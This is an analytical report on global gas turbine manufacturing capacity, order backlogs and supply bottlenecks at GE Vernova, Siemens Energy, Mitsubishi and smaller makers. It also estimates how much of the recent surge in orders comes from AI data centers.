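# Global gas turbine manufacturing capacity and AI-driven demand, in gigawatts per year

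## What do the gigawatt figures count, and why did turbine makers cut capacity?

A gas turbine compresses air and burns fuel in it, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades that spin a shaft. In a power station, the shaft drives a generator. Makers rate each machine by the electric power it can deliver, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW), and analysts track the industry in gigawatts per year. Three companies make most of the large machines: GE Vernova, which was the power business of General Electric (GE) until 2024; Siemens Energy, which Siemens split off in 2020; and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, whose turbine business is Mitsubishi Power.

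Developers of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) have recently joined electric utilities in the queue for gas turbines. The bank J.P. Morgan expects about 120 GW of orders in 2026, against manufacturing capacity of about 64 GW a year, according to an article in the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* (王 and 徐, 2026, *燃气轮机第二梯队争抢AI电力缺口*). The size of that gap depends first on what each figure includes.

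Heavy-duty turbines are designed for power stations, and the sizes relevant here start at about 100 MW. Each of three new units at Plant Yates in Georgia delivers about 441 MW on natural gas, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, are smaller and start faster. They suit projects like the 100 MW station in Reuters' *GE Vernova to supply gas turbines for new Missouri power plant*. Industrial turbines range from a few megawatts to several tens, and factories and oil and gas operators have traditionally bought them to produce power or heat, or to drive pumps and compressors. Heavy-duty turbines generally cost less and burn less fuel per megawatt, but small ones arrive sooner, and a data center can add several as it grows.

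### From reservation to power plant

A large turbine appears in several sets of statistics by the time it produces electricity. Oglethorpe Power, which supplies electric cooperatives in Georgia, signed a slot reservation with GE Vernova in the last quarter of 2024 for a new plant in Monroe County, and GE Vernova expected to book the firm order in 2025. Oglethorpe's *Smarr Combined Cycle Energy Facility Environmental Assessment* is dated August 2025, when the project was still going through permitting. The plant should begin operating in 2029. The same turbines therefore count toward reservations in 2024, planned orders in 2025, shipments in some later year and capacity additions in 2029.

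A reservation commits the buyer to much less than an order does. Root reported in *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* that when the Canadian producer Maxim Power reserved a slot for one large turbine, it agreed to pay a nonrefundable deposit and left the price to be negotiated later. Only some totals include reservations. For 2024, GE Vernova (2025) reported about 20 GW of gas orders and, separately, 9 GW of slot reservations, so either 20 or 29 GW is a fair figure for that year's demand.

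The figures for different stages can differ much more. GE Vernova signed 24 GW of new contracts in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *4Q & Full Year 2025 Financial Results & Outlook* (2026). Its combined total of firm orders and reservations rose by 21 GW, from 62 to 83, which implies that it shipped about 3 GW. Firm orders alone rose from 33 to 40 GW, and adding back the 3 GW shipped gives roughly 10 GW of firm orders for the quarter. These estimates rely on rounded figures and assume no cancellations. The quarterly total is therefore 24 GW if one counts signed contracts, about 10 GW for firm orders and about 3 GW for shipments. Annualizing the contract figure would give 96 GW, while the company expected to ship "high teens" of gigawatts in all of 2026.

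Turbine gigawatts and plant gigawatts differ too. In a combined-cycle plant the gas turbine supplies about two thirds of the output, and a steam turbine running on its exhaust heat supplies the rest. A 1.2 GW plant therefore needs about 0.8 GW of gas turbine:

1.2 GW × 2/3 = 0.8 GW

The turbine maker books 0.8 GW of gas turbines for a combined-cycle plant that counts as 1.2 GW in statistics on new power plants, because the steam turbine supplies the rest. By the same ratio, Oglethorpe's plant, listed at over 1,400 MW in Turbomachinery Magazine's *Georgia Oglethorpe Power Selects GE Vernova’s Turbomachinery for New Natural Gas Plant* (2025), would need a little over 0.9 GW of gas turbines. An output of 60 GW of gas turbines could therefore support 90 GW of combined-cycle plants, but only 60 GW of plants if every buyer omits the steam turbine, as at Yates. Comparing factory output with planned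 power plants requires an estimate of the mix of plants with and without steam turbines.

Sources also differ in which machines they count, and some include only those above 100 MW. J.P. Morgan's 38 GW of orders for the second quarter of 2026, cited by 王 and 徐, included 6.4 GW of machines under 20 MW, about a sixth of the total. Sources also treat China differently. Martos (2024), in *Leading three manufacturers providing two-thirds of turbines for gas-fired power plants*, found about 46 GW of gas-fired capacity under construction there, and credited the output of Chinese joint ventures to their foreign partners. Her figure of almost 55 GW for GE Vernova includes such machines. It is also a total accumulated over several years of building, so it isn't comparable with an annual rate. Even one company's figures for one year can disagree. GE (2003) reported shipping 323 heavy-duty turbines in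 2002, while its next annual report gave that year's sales as 362 "large" ones.

### The boom of 2000 and the contraction of the 2010s

Turbine makers are cautious now because of two earlier upswings. In the late 1990s, the United States opened much of its electricity market to independent companies, setting off a boom in "merchant" plants, which sold power at market prices and lacked the captive customers of a traditional utility. US generating capacity grew by an average of 35 GW a year from 2000 through 2005, nearly all of it gas-fired, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2014). From 2006 through 2012, average growth fell to 19 GW a year, less than half of it gas-fired.

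Developers had built more plants than the market needed. EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011) reports that they had intended combined-cycle plants to run 50 to 70% of the time, but that the plants ran only about 34% of the time in 2003. Electricity demand was growing slowly, and gas was becoming more expensive.

Turbine makers were affected by the change before most of those plants had opened. In July 2002 GE (2002) forecast that its US turbine orders and shipments would fall by 80% or more within two years, and announced 2,500 job cuts. The head of its power business expected new orders of no more than 50 GW a year in 2003 and 2004, half the 2002 figure, according to Modern Power Systems' *GE shows the H turbine to the world*. Orders have therefore reached about 100 GW in a year before, and a slump followed the last time they did.

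GE's sales of large turbines fell from 362 in 2002 to 208 in 2003. Its annual report used the phrase "U.S. power bubble" and disclosed that customers who cancelled had paid termination fees worth $0.9 billion in 2002 and $0.6 billion in 2003, after associated costs. The 2002 fees made up about a seventh of the power division's operating profit. These contract terms protected GE's income for a while, but they could not keep the factories busy, and operating profit fell by 35% in 2003 even with the fees.

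A second upswing began later in that decade and lasted into the early 2010s, helped by cheap shale gas and power investment around the world. GE bet that it would continue, and completed its purchase of the French company Alstom's power business in November 2015. *General Electric Misread the Energy Transition* (Buckley, Hipple and Sanzillo, 2019) reports that in March 2017 GE was still forecasting about 78 GW of new orders a year for the coming decade. By the end of 2017, GE had cut its forecast for that year to 40 GW, and in March 2019 it expected 25 to 30 GW a year for the foreseeable future.

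Siemens (2017) gave the clearest measure of the excess capacity that November. It expected world demand for turbines above 100 MW to level out at around 110 a year, little more than a quarter of the roughly 400 it estimated as the "technical manufacturing capacity" of all producers. Siemens gave no equivalent in gigawatts, but at an assumed average of 250 MW per machine, demand would be about 28 GW a year, close to GE's later outlook, and capacity would be 100 GW. The capacity estimate is what the plants could have made in principle, which is more than they had the staff and parts to deliver.

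Siemens then planned to cut about 6,900 jobs, some 6,100 of them in its Power and Gas division, and to close two German sites. Three weeks later GE (2017) announced about 12,000 job cuts in its power business, which The Wall Street Journal (2017) put at nearly 18% of the unit's workforce. GE cited overcapacity, lower use of existing plants and the growth of renewables. In October 2018 GE (2018) wrote off $22 billion of goodwill (the amount a buyer pays for a company above the book value of its assets) in the power business. Buckley and colleagues, who put the charge at $23 billion, trace most of it to Alstom. They write for an institute that favors a faster move away from fossil fuels, but GE also said that it had misjudged the market.

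The depth of the trough also depends on what is counted. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a regional head of Mitsubishi Power puts present demand above 100 GW a year, more than triple an average of 30 GW in the decade before COVID-19. Buckley and colleagues give an average of 68 GW for 2000–2015 and describe the 40 GW of 2017 as the lowest in twenty years. If that is right, every year from 2010 to 2016 was above 40 GW, and the ten-year average could not have been 30 GW on the same basis. The Mitsubishi average must cover either a narrower class of machine or only the last years of the decade. Present demand of 100 GW would be about one and a half times the 2000–2015 average.

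### Why a maker with a long queue may not build

According to 王 and 徐, it usually takes three to five years to set up new production lines for heavy-duty turbines and the supply chain for their hottest parts. The owner then needs a decade or more of steady sales to earn back the cost, but a queue raises prices at once. GE Vernova told investors in January 2026 that its gas turbine reservations carried higher prices than the orders already on its books. It also said that the expected profit in its equipment backlog, across all its businesses, had grown by $8 billion in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined.

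In an example with invented numbers, a maker can build 20 GW a year. Customers want 25 GW a year for five years, and then demand halves to 12.5 GW. A new line costs $2 billion, opens after three years and adds 5 GW a year. Each gigawatt sold earns $100 million before the cost of the line. Customers the maker cannot serve buy elsewhere.

| Hypothetical ten-year profit, $ billion (undiscounted) | Demand halves after year 5 | Demand stays at 25 GW |
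|---|---|---|
| No new line | 16.25 | 20.00 |
| New line | 15.25 | 21.50 |
| New line, and profit per GW falls 10% once it opens | 14.13 | 19.75 |

If demand halves, the new line is useful for only two years. It sells an extra 10 GW and recovers $1 billion of its $2 billion cost. If demand lasts, it earns $1.5 billion more than it cost. On these numbers, building is profitable on average only if the maker puts the chance of a slump below 60%. The last row adds the effect on prices. A shorter queue weakens the maker's bargaining position on every turbine it sells, including those from the old lines. A 10% fall in profit per gigawatt cancels the gain even if demand never drops.

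Now suppose the customers wait instead of leaving. In the slump case they want 187.5 GW over the ten years, and the old factories can build 200 GW in that time. Without the new line, the maker still sells the same amount, some of it later, so the line costs $2 billion and brings in no extra revenue.

A halving has precedent in this industry. GE's sales of large turbines fell by 43% in 2003 and by about 60% in 2018, from 102 machines to 42, according to Buckley and colleagues. The example also leaves out service contracts, under which makers maintain turbines for decades, often for fees that depend on running hours. In 2016 GE's power business took in about $15 billion from services and $10 billion from turbine sales. A surplus of plants also reduces service income, because idle turbines need less maintenance.

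How much money a company risks depends on how it expands. In 2025, GE Vernova installed more than 200 new machines in its existing factories and added nearly 1,000 production workers. This commits far less money than building a new plant. An industry veteran told 王 and 徐 that boards of companies with dispersed shareholders demand strict proof of a return, so even managers who wanted to expand quickly would struggle to win approval.

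Turbine makers that expand cautiously risk losing customers, because data center developers want power within a year or two and other suppliers are ready to provide it. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea took 13% of new orders in the first quarter of 2026 and plans to triple its output by 2028, according to 王 and 徐. Italy's Ansaldo Energia won an order for eight turbines in Texas, its first for a new US power plant in 30 years. An incumbent that loses a sale also loses the service contract, which in Oglethorpe's case runs for 20 years. Buyers can also avoid the queue by using fuel cells or mobile generators. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, played down the threat from these alternatives in October 2025, citing their higher cost per megawatt and higher fuel bills, Utility Dive reported. He accepted that smaller aeroderivative turbines were benefiting from the rush, but expected heavy-duty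 machines to be the cheaper option in the 2030s.

His answer is reasonable for a utility planning a plant to run for thirty years. It is weaker for a data center that loses revenue every month it lacks power, since such a buyer may be happy to pay more for fuel to start sooner. Market concentration protects the incumbents better. Buckley and colleagues estimate that three companies held roughly 80% of the world market in 2019, and a newcomer to heavy-duty machines needs thousands of hours of testing before a design can enter commercial service. As long as all three hold back, each loses few sales by doing so, and Siemens Energy's management has called the industry's expansion "very rational". But the companies may not hold back indefinitely. In October 2025 Strazik saw no justification yet for going beyond 20 GW a year, and by September 2026 GE Vernova was preparing its suppliers for an annualized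 rate of 24 GW in 2028.

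## How many gigawatts of turbines can the world make each year?

The world's factories can build roughly 60 to 70 GW of gas turbines a year. The most detailed count is BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, which draws on a database of 44 assembly plants at 26 manufacturers. BloombergNEF expects announced additions of 35 GW to bring annual capacity to 102 GW by 2030, which implies about 67 GW today.

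BloombergNEF also expects heavy-duty capacity to grow by 59% and to make up 72% of the 2030 total. From these two percentages one can work out the heavy-duty part:

2030: 102 GW × 0.72 ≈ 73 GW

Today: 73 GW ÷ 1.59 ≈ 46 GW

Industrial and aeroderivative turbines account for the other 21 GW today and about 29 GW in 2030. Comparing heavy-duty orders with the full 67 GW therefore overstates the capacity available for them by almost half. Even 73 GW is less than the roughly 100 GW that Siemens's 2017 estimate of technical capacity implied, and some of the present expansion replaces capacity that manufacturers had closed.

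Other estimates of present capacity are close to BloombergNEF's. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* gives 60 to 70 GW, and J.P. Morgan gives 64 GW. J.P. Morgan's order data include machines as small as 3 MW, so its capacity figure presumably does too. Wood Mackenzie's range is well above 46 GW, so it must also include smaller turbines, unless the two firms disagree widely about the large ones. The agreement is reassuring, but the analysts probably rely on many of the same company announcements.

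Estimates for 2030 differ more. According to 王 and 徐, J.P. Morgan expects 95 GW a year after 2030. In an analysis for S&P Global, *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, Luckow (2026) expects manufacturers' plans to raise capacity by about 30% by 2030, compared with BloombergNEF's 52%. From 67 GW, 30% growth would give 87 GW.

S&P Global may be starting from a higher capacity, since it would need a base of about 78 GW to reach 102 GW with 30% growth. A later starting date would explain part of the difference, because GE Vernova was raising its capacity from 15 to 20 GW during 2026. Adding those 5 GW to the 67 GW gives 72 GW, which 30% growth would raise to 94 GW. S&P Global may also leave out plans it considers doubtful. A range of 87 to 102 GW for 2030 covers all three forecasts, and the upper end assumes that every manufacturer completes its announced plans.

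### Expansion plans by maker

The three largest makers hold about 66% of current capacity, or 44 GW, and account for 28 of the 35 GW that BloombergNEF expects the industry to add. Almost all of their growth comes from existing plants.

GE Vernova has the most detailed schedule. GE Vernova (2025) told investors in December that it was on track for an annualized rate of 20 GW by the third quarter of 2026. On its July earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) kept that date, repeated its target of 24 GW in 2028 and added a target of 30 GW in 2030. BloombergNEF's summary does not divide the 28 GW among the three companies, so it is unclear whether its total includes the 30 GW target. If it counted only 24 GW for GE Vernova, the industry's announced plans now come to about 108 GW.

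According to Wood Mackenzie, GE Vernova's first step would raise its output from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by late 2026. That is 40 to 60% more machines, but going from recent shipments of about 12 GW a year to 20 GW requires two thirds more gigawatts. Larger turbines or additional aeroderivatives would have to supply the difference. Larger turbines are a likely source, since the HA, the company's biggest model, makes up more than half of the gigawatts it has under contract.

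The first step is also cheap. Wood Mackenzie puts its cost at just over $160 million, or about $32 million for each of the 5 GW of added capacity. It expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt, or $600 million per gigawatt, by the end of 2027. At that price, a profit margin of about 5% on one year's extra output would repay the investment, although this excludes what suppliers must spend.

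By July 2026 GE Vernova had installed 325 new machine tools in its gas turbine factories, and it planned to have about 400 by the end of the year. Strazik said these would largely support production at 20 GW a year and preparations for 2028. Reaching 30 GW a year will take more machines, which the company intends to fit into its existing buildings and pay for with customers' deposits. The company set the 30 GW target three months before *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) reported a slowdown in its new orders and reservations.

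In February 2026 Siemens Energy announced that it would reopen its plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, and spend $350 million on expanding it, according to 王 and 徐. The company closed the plant in the last slump, and it had stood idle since 2020. The $350 million is probably part of the $1 billion US investment program that Wood Mackenzie mentions. This spending can't be converted directly into gigawatts of turbine capacity, because the plant will make grid equipment as well as turbines. Siemens Energy has also moved key plants to round-the-clock operation, which raises output quickly, but a factory can do this only once.

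Wood Mackenzie reports that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plans to double its capacity through 2028. The company emphasizes shorter production times and fuller use of its existing lines.

Smaller makers are growing faster. 王 and 徐 give gigawatt targets for Doosan Enerbility, for the oilfield equipment company Baker Hughes, and for Solar Turbines, a subsidiary of the construction machinery maker Caterpillar.

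| Maker | Starting point | Target | Date | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | About 3 GW a quarter | 20 GW, annualized | Third quarter of 2026 | On track in July | GE Vernova |
| GE Vernova | 20 GW | 24 GW, annualized | 2028 | Castings and forgings due in 2027 | GE Vernova |
| GE Vernova | 24 GW | 30 GW a year | 2030 | New in July; needs more machines | GE Vernova |
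| Siemens Energy | Charlotte plant idle since 2020 | $350 million expansion | – | Announced in February | 王 and 徐 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | – | Twice present capacity | 2028 | Planned | Wood Mackenzie |
| Doosan Enerbility | 1.5 GW in 2025 | 4.6 GW a year | 2028 | Expanding its Changwon plant | 王 and 徐 |
| Baker Hughes | 1.3 GW | 3.6 GW a year | 2028 | Adding hot-section parts and assembly | 王 and 徐 |
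| Solar Turbines | 1.2 GW in 2025 | 3 GW a year | 2030 | Expanding in phases | 王 and 徐 |
| Ansaldo Energia | – | 28% more capacity | 2030 | Expanding assembly lines | BloombergNEF |

The targets for Doosan, Baker Hughes and Solar Turbines add up to 7.2 GW of new capacity, while BloombergNEF expects all 23 makers outside the top three to add only about 7 GW. It expects Solar Turbines to grow by close to 80%, compared with 150% in 王 and 徐, and Baker Hughes by 28%, compared with about 180%. Applying BloombergNEF's percentages to the same starting points would give almost 3 GW less new capacity. The two sources may be counting different machines, since Baker Hughes and Solar Turbines also sell turbines that drive compressors and pumps. BloombergNEF may also expect the companies to build only part of what they say they will.

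Doosan, Baker Hughes and Solar Turbines together can make about 4 GW a year today, yet BloombergNEF attributes about 23 GW to makers outside the top three. Chinese companies probably account for much of the remaining 19 GW. Shanghai Electric said in April 2026 that its production was full through 2027. Dongfang Electric has exported its own 50 MW turbine, the G50, and in August it shipped the larger M701F4 to Cambodia. The M701F4 is a Mitsubishi design, so it could be counted under either company. Some firms that sell turbine power to data centers add nothing to the total. For example, China's Jereh, an oilfield services company, assembles generating sets from turbines it buys from other manufacturers.

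### Shipments compared with capacity

GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026, or 12 GW annualized. Its target of 20 GW a year did not apply until the following quarter. Strazik told analysts in July that output would rise from about 3 GW a quarter to 5 GW "starting in the third quarter". In his prepared remarks on the same call, he spoke less precisely and described the company as having already reached the 20 GW rate.

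GE Vernova shipped 29 turbines in the second quarter, 16 of them aeroderivatives. The other 13 were heavy-duty machines, a rate of 52 a year, which matches Wood Mackenzie's figure of about 50 before the expansion. At 3 GW in each of the first two quarters and 5 GW in each of the last two, GE Vernova would ship about 16 GW in 2026. In January it forecast "high teens", so it would need to ship slightly more than 5 GW a quarter in the second half, unless the difference is due to rounding.

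*GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) gives the third-quarter results in dollars, not gigawatts. Company-wide revenue rose 27% to $12.6 billion, an increase of about $2.7 billion. The grid equipment business contributed about $1.3 billion of that. Management had expected wind revenue to fall, so the remaining $1.4 billion probably came from the power business. This is consistent with higher turbine shipments but does not confirm that they reached 5 GW, because turbine prices had also risen and power revenue includes maintenance.

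A single quarter is a rough guide to annual output. The largest turbines can each deliver more than 400 MW, so if one leaves the factory a week late and is counted in the next quarter, the annualized rate drops by more than 1.6 GW.

Siemens Energy delivered 6 GW between April and June 2026, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). That was more than GE Vernova shipped in the same period. Together the two companies shipped 9 GW, or 36 GW annualized. This total excludes Mitsubishi, so BloombergNEF's implied capacity of 44 GW a year for the three largest makers is plausible.

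Strazik said that an aeroderivative turbine might need about six months of work on site before it produces power, and that a heavy-duty turbine might need 18 months after leaving the factory. Heavy-duty turbines that GE Vernova ships in 2030 would therefore start operating mostly in 2031 and 2032. Developers sometimes install aeroderivatives first and run the site on them until the larger machines are ready.

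### Parts and skilled labor

An assembly plant can finish only as many turbines as it has complete sets of parts for. If a maker has room to assemble 24 GW a year but can buy blades for only 20 GW, it will ship 20 GW. Adding up the capacity of 44 assembly plants misses this limit, especially where several makers depend on the same supplier. Two companies may each plan realistically around the same foundry's expansion, but the foundry may still be unable to supply both.

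BloombergNEF says the bottlenecks in turbine production come before final assembly. Javier Cavada, a Mitsubishi Power executive, likewise told S&P Global that the physical capacity of supply chains limits production more than capital or demand does.

Wood Mackenzie considers single-crystal blades the critical bottleneck. The first rows of blades, and the fixed vanes that direct gas onto them, work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. Air flowing through narrow internal channels cools them, and a ceramic coating shields the surface. A single-crystal blade lacks the boundaries between small crystals along which ordinary cast metal slowly stretches and cracks at high temperature.

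To make a single-crystal turbine blade, a foundry pours molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mold and then draws the mold slowly out of the furnace's hot zone. The metal solidifies from one end, and a single crystal grows through the whole blade. Inspectors reject blades with stray crystals or misplaced cooling channels. A foundry that wants to expand therefore needs new furnaces and a long period of trial casting before enough of its blades pass, and the turbine maker must approve the results. Only a handful of suppliers worldwide can cast these blades at scale. They also make blades for jet engines, which is one reason BloombergNEF expects aeroderivative capacity to grow by only 39%.

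Large forgings are a different problem because few presses are big enough to make them. The disks and shafts of a heavy-duty rotor start as ingots weighing many tons, which a press squeezes into shape. The forge then heat-treats each piece and checks it for hidden flaws with ultrasound, because a disk that breaks at full speed can destroy the turbine. A new press is a major investment, and the suppliers, like the turbine makers, remember the last slump.

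Blades and some rotor parts also need special alloys, which producers melt under vacuum to keep out impurities. Aircraft engine and defense companies compete for the same metal. BloombergNEF also lists rare-earth materials among the industry's concerns. The rare earth yttrium stabilizes the ceramic coating on the blades, so a shortage can delay an entire turbine, even though yttrium makes up very little of its weight.

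Shortages of generators, control systems and heat recovery steam generators (the boilers that turn a turbine's exhaust heat into steam) can delay a power plant, but they do not stop a factory from completing gas turbines. A project without a steam turbine does not need the boiler, though it still needs a generator and controls.

The supply of skilled labor limits both turbine makers and their suppliers. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) points out that a new factory needs enough well-trained workers nearby, and that every subcontractor faces the same difficulty. GE Vernova began hiring for its 20 GW rate more than a year in advance so recruits could train beside experienced staff. During that time it paid them for little extra output, which a large company with customers' deposits can afford more easily than a small foundry.

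These constraints make GE Vernova's 2028 target of 24 GW more credible than its 2030 target of 30 GW. Strazik said the company could already see the castings and forgings needed for 24 GW arriving in 2027. For 30 GW, he said more vaguely that it had secured "significant supply chain capacity", and suppliers still have several years to deliver those parts.

Maintenance will need some of the same parts as new turbines. GE Vernova had 130 HA turbines running in July 2026, and 325 in service or under contract. Each needs a major overhaul about every four years when it runs continuously, so the present fleet would require about 33 overhauls a year and the full 325 about 81. Strazik expects this work to take up some of the new capacity by the mid-2030s. That would give GE Vernova a use for its added machines if orders fall, but it would also leave less than the full 30 GW for new turbines.

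## How much turbine demand is there, and how much comes from AI?

Buyers ordered about 100 GW of gas turbines in 2025, roughly one and a half times what the world's factories can build in a year, and orders in 2026 are running higher. Data center projects account for a fifth of the gigawatts that GE Vernova has under contract. Data centers probably account for closer to a third of world orders if the turbines that utilities buy to supply them are included.

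J.P. Morgan has the most complete series of turbine orders. 王 and 徐 report its figures as 57 GW in 2024, about 100 GW in 2025 and 67 GW in the first half of 2026. The bank forecasts a record 120 GW for 2026, which implies 53 GW in the second half, slightly less than the roughly 57 GW ordered in the same period of 2025.

The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group that favors renewables, gives a much higher figure for 2024, about 80 GW, according to Argus Media's *Philippines, Vietnam face gas turbine shortage* (2025). IEEFA may be counting whole power plants, since 57 GW of gas turbines could support up to 85 GW of combined-cycle plants. It may also include slot reservations, of which GE Vernova alone signed 9 GW that year. Estimated growth in 2025 depends on which 2024 figure is used. Orders grew by 75% on J.P. Morgan's figures, but a rise from 80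 to 100 GW would be only 25%.

Wood Mackenzie writes that global orders "sat at" 110 GW at the end of 2025. This probably means orders placed during the year, not all orders awaiting delivery, because Wood Mackenzie compares the figure with annual manufacturing capacity and J.P. Morgan's total for 2025 is close to it. The worldwide backlog was also probably larger than 110 GW. J.P. Morgan estimates that the three largest makers' firm orders awaiting delivery rose from about 89 GW in mid-2025 to 157 GW in mid-2026, so they were probably near 120 GW at the end of 2025, before counting other manufacturers.

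About half of the 2025 orders came from the United States. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) puts US orders at 51 GW, compared with 66 GW in 2000 and no more than 11 GW a year in the period before 2024. US buyers ordered another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026. J.P. Morgan's figures imply world orders of 29 GW in that quarter, which would put the US share above 60%, although the two firms may not count the same machines.

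Siemens Energy expects demand to stay at this level. In June 2026 it raised its outlook for the coming years from 90–100 GW to 110–120 GW a year, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The article calls these gigawatts "installations" and "annual additions", but they are almost certainly orders. Developers cannot install turbines faster than factories make them, and announced manufacturing capacity reaches only about 102 GW a year in 2030. The outlook would be too high for installations even if it included the steam turbines in combined-cycle plants, because today's 67 GW of gas turbine manufacturing capacity could support at most about 100 GW of plants a year. Siemens Energy also spoke of a "market", which turbine makers normally measure in orders.

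| Period | Orders, GW | Region | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57 | World | J.P. Morgan, in 王 and 徐 |
| 2024 | About 80 | World | IEEFA, in Argus Media |
| 2025 | About 100 | World | J.P. Morgan, in 王 and 徐 |
| 2025 | 110 | World | Wood Mackenzie |
| 2025 | 51 | United States | S&P Global |
| First half of 2026 | 67 | World | J.P. Morgan, in 王 and 徐 |
| 2026, forecast | 120 | World | J.P. Morgan, in 王 and 徐 |
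| Coming years, per year | 110–120 | World | Siemens Energy, in S&P Global |

### Backlogs and the length of the queue

GE Vernova's combined firm orders and slot reservations have nearly tripled since the end of 2024. They totaled 55 GW in mid-2025 (GE Vernova, 2025), including 17 GW signed in the first half of that year. If the company shipped about 6 GW in the same months, it started 2025 with about 44 GW. By September 2026 the total was 122 GW, according to *Redburn's Gas Turbine Oversupply Warning* (Prior, 2026).

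| GE Vernova, GW at the end of | Firm orders | Slot reservations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | – | – | 55 |
| September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| September 2026 | – | – | 122 |

GE Vernova would need 6.1 years to build the 122 GW in its queue at 20 GW a year, or 5.1 years at its 2028 target of 24 GW a year. The firm orders it held in June 2026 would take only 2.7 years at the lower rate or 2.2 at the higher, so most of the queue consists of slot reservations. The company expected customers to convert enough reservations in the second half of 2026 for firm orders to make up most of the queue again.

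It is easy to count a turbine twice when its reservation becomes a firm order. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova's backlog of firm orders rose by 9 GW after it shipped 3 GW, so it must have booked about 12 GW of orders. About 10 GW of that came from existing reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Total reservations still rose by 7 GW, so customers must have signed about 17 GW of new ones. Adding the 12 GW of orders to the 17 GW of reservations gives 29 GW, but that includes the 10 GW of converted reservations, and the company signed only about 20 GW of new business.

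J.P. Morgan's order totals appear to count a turbine when the order becomes firm. Between April and June 2026, GE Vernova booked 12 GW of firm orders and Siemens Energy booked 15 GW, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. Mitsubishi sold ten large turbines, perhaps 4 GW. These orders add up to 31 GW, which leaves 7 GW of J.P. Morgan's world total of 38 GW for all other makers. Counting GE Vernova's 20 GW of new contracts instead of its firm orders would bring the three companies to 39 GW, more than the world total. Part of the surge in 2026 orders therefore reflects decisions buyers made in 2025, when they reserved their slots.

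GE Vernova's contract signings have been less steady than its growing backlog suggests. It signed 8, 9, 12 and 24 GW of contracts in the four quarters of 2025, then 21 and 20 GW in the first two quarters of 2026. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) gives 52 GW for the first nine months of 2026, so the third quarter brought about 11 GW. The backlog still grew because the company shipped less than that. These figures imply shipments of about 5 GW in the quarter, in line with its 20 GW annualized target, though rounding could shift the estimate by a gigawatt or two. Customers signing now may have to wait until 2031, which could discourage some of them. GE Vernova expected that by the end of 2026 it would have sold most of its output through 2030 and more than half of its 2031 slots.

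Siemens Energy had 69 GW of firm orders in June 2026, nearly four and a half years of output at the 15 to 16 GW it expected to deliver in the financial year ending that September. It expected firm orders and reservations to total 90 to 100 GW by September, or about six years of output at the same rate. Jaffe nevertheless gives a waiting time of about three years. The company is adding capacity for medium-sized turbines, which shortens the wait for those models, and some customers order early for plants they will build later. A particular buyer may therefore wait more or less time than the backlog divided by annual output.

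Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines was 35 GW, and it is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to S&P Global. Adding the firm orders of the three companies gives 157 GW, the same as J.P. Morgan's estimate:

53 GW + 69 GW + 35 GW = 157 GW

### The data center share of orders

Of the three largest makers, only GE Vernova gives a percentage for data centers. GE Vernova (2026) said in April that about 20% of its gigawatts under contract were "explicitly supporting data centers" and the other 80% were with traditional customers. It gave the same split in July, which implies that data centers accounted for about 23 GW of the 116 GW under contract in June. The April statement refers to gigawatts, although ServerNews describes the 20% as a share of the company's roughly 100 gas customers.

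Siemens Energy puts the industry-wide "base market" at 70 to 80 GW a year and expects data centers to add a significant amount. Subtracting this base from its outlook of 110 to 120 GW leaves about 40 GW a year, or a third of all orders. The evidence from Mitsubishi is only indirect. Javier Cavada, the regional head who described demand above 100 GW a year, ranks US data centers as the leading source of growth. Yet four of the ten large turbines that Mitsubishi sold between April and June went to the United States, and the other six went to Japan.

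Orders for small turbines are a clearer sign of data center demand. J.P. Morgan found that orders for machines of 3 to 20 MW rose from 2.3 GW in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.4 GW in the second. Baker Hughes sold 76 turbines in North America in the second quarter, with a combined output of 1.3 GW, or about 17 MW each. It has doubled its target for data center equipment orders in 2025–2027 to $3 billion, and turbines make up more than half of that. GE Vernova also sells its aeroderivatives to data centers as temporary "bridge power". Oil and gas companies buy small turbines as well, so data centers accounted for less than the full 6.4 GW.

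The larger uncertainty is how many turbines utilities buy to power data centers. Suppose a technology company plans a 500 MW data center and signs a supply contract with the local utility, which then orders a gas turbine to meet the new load. The turbine maker records a sale to a traditional customer, though it would have counted the same turbine as data center demand if the technology company had bought it directly. GE Vernova's 20% is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full estimate.

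Forecasts of US electricity demand give a rough size for the hidden part. S&P Global expects data centers to cause over half of the growth in US demand through 2035, and McKinsey, cited by 王 and 徐, attributes about three quarters of the growth over the next decade to them. If turbine orders follow demand growth in these proportions, data centers accounted for 26 to 38 GW of the 51 GW that US buyers ordered in 2025. That is 26 to 38% of world orders, which is consistent with Siemens Energy's implied third. This estimate is too high to the extent that US utilities are replacing old plants, but it also leaves out data centers in other countries, which makes it too low.

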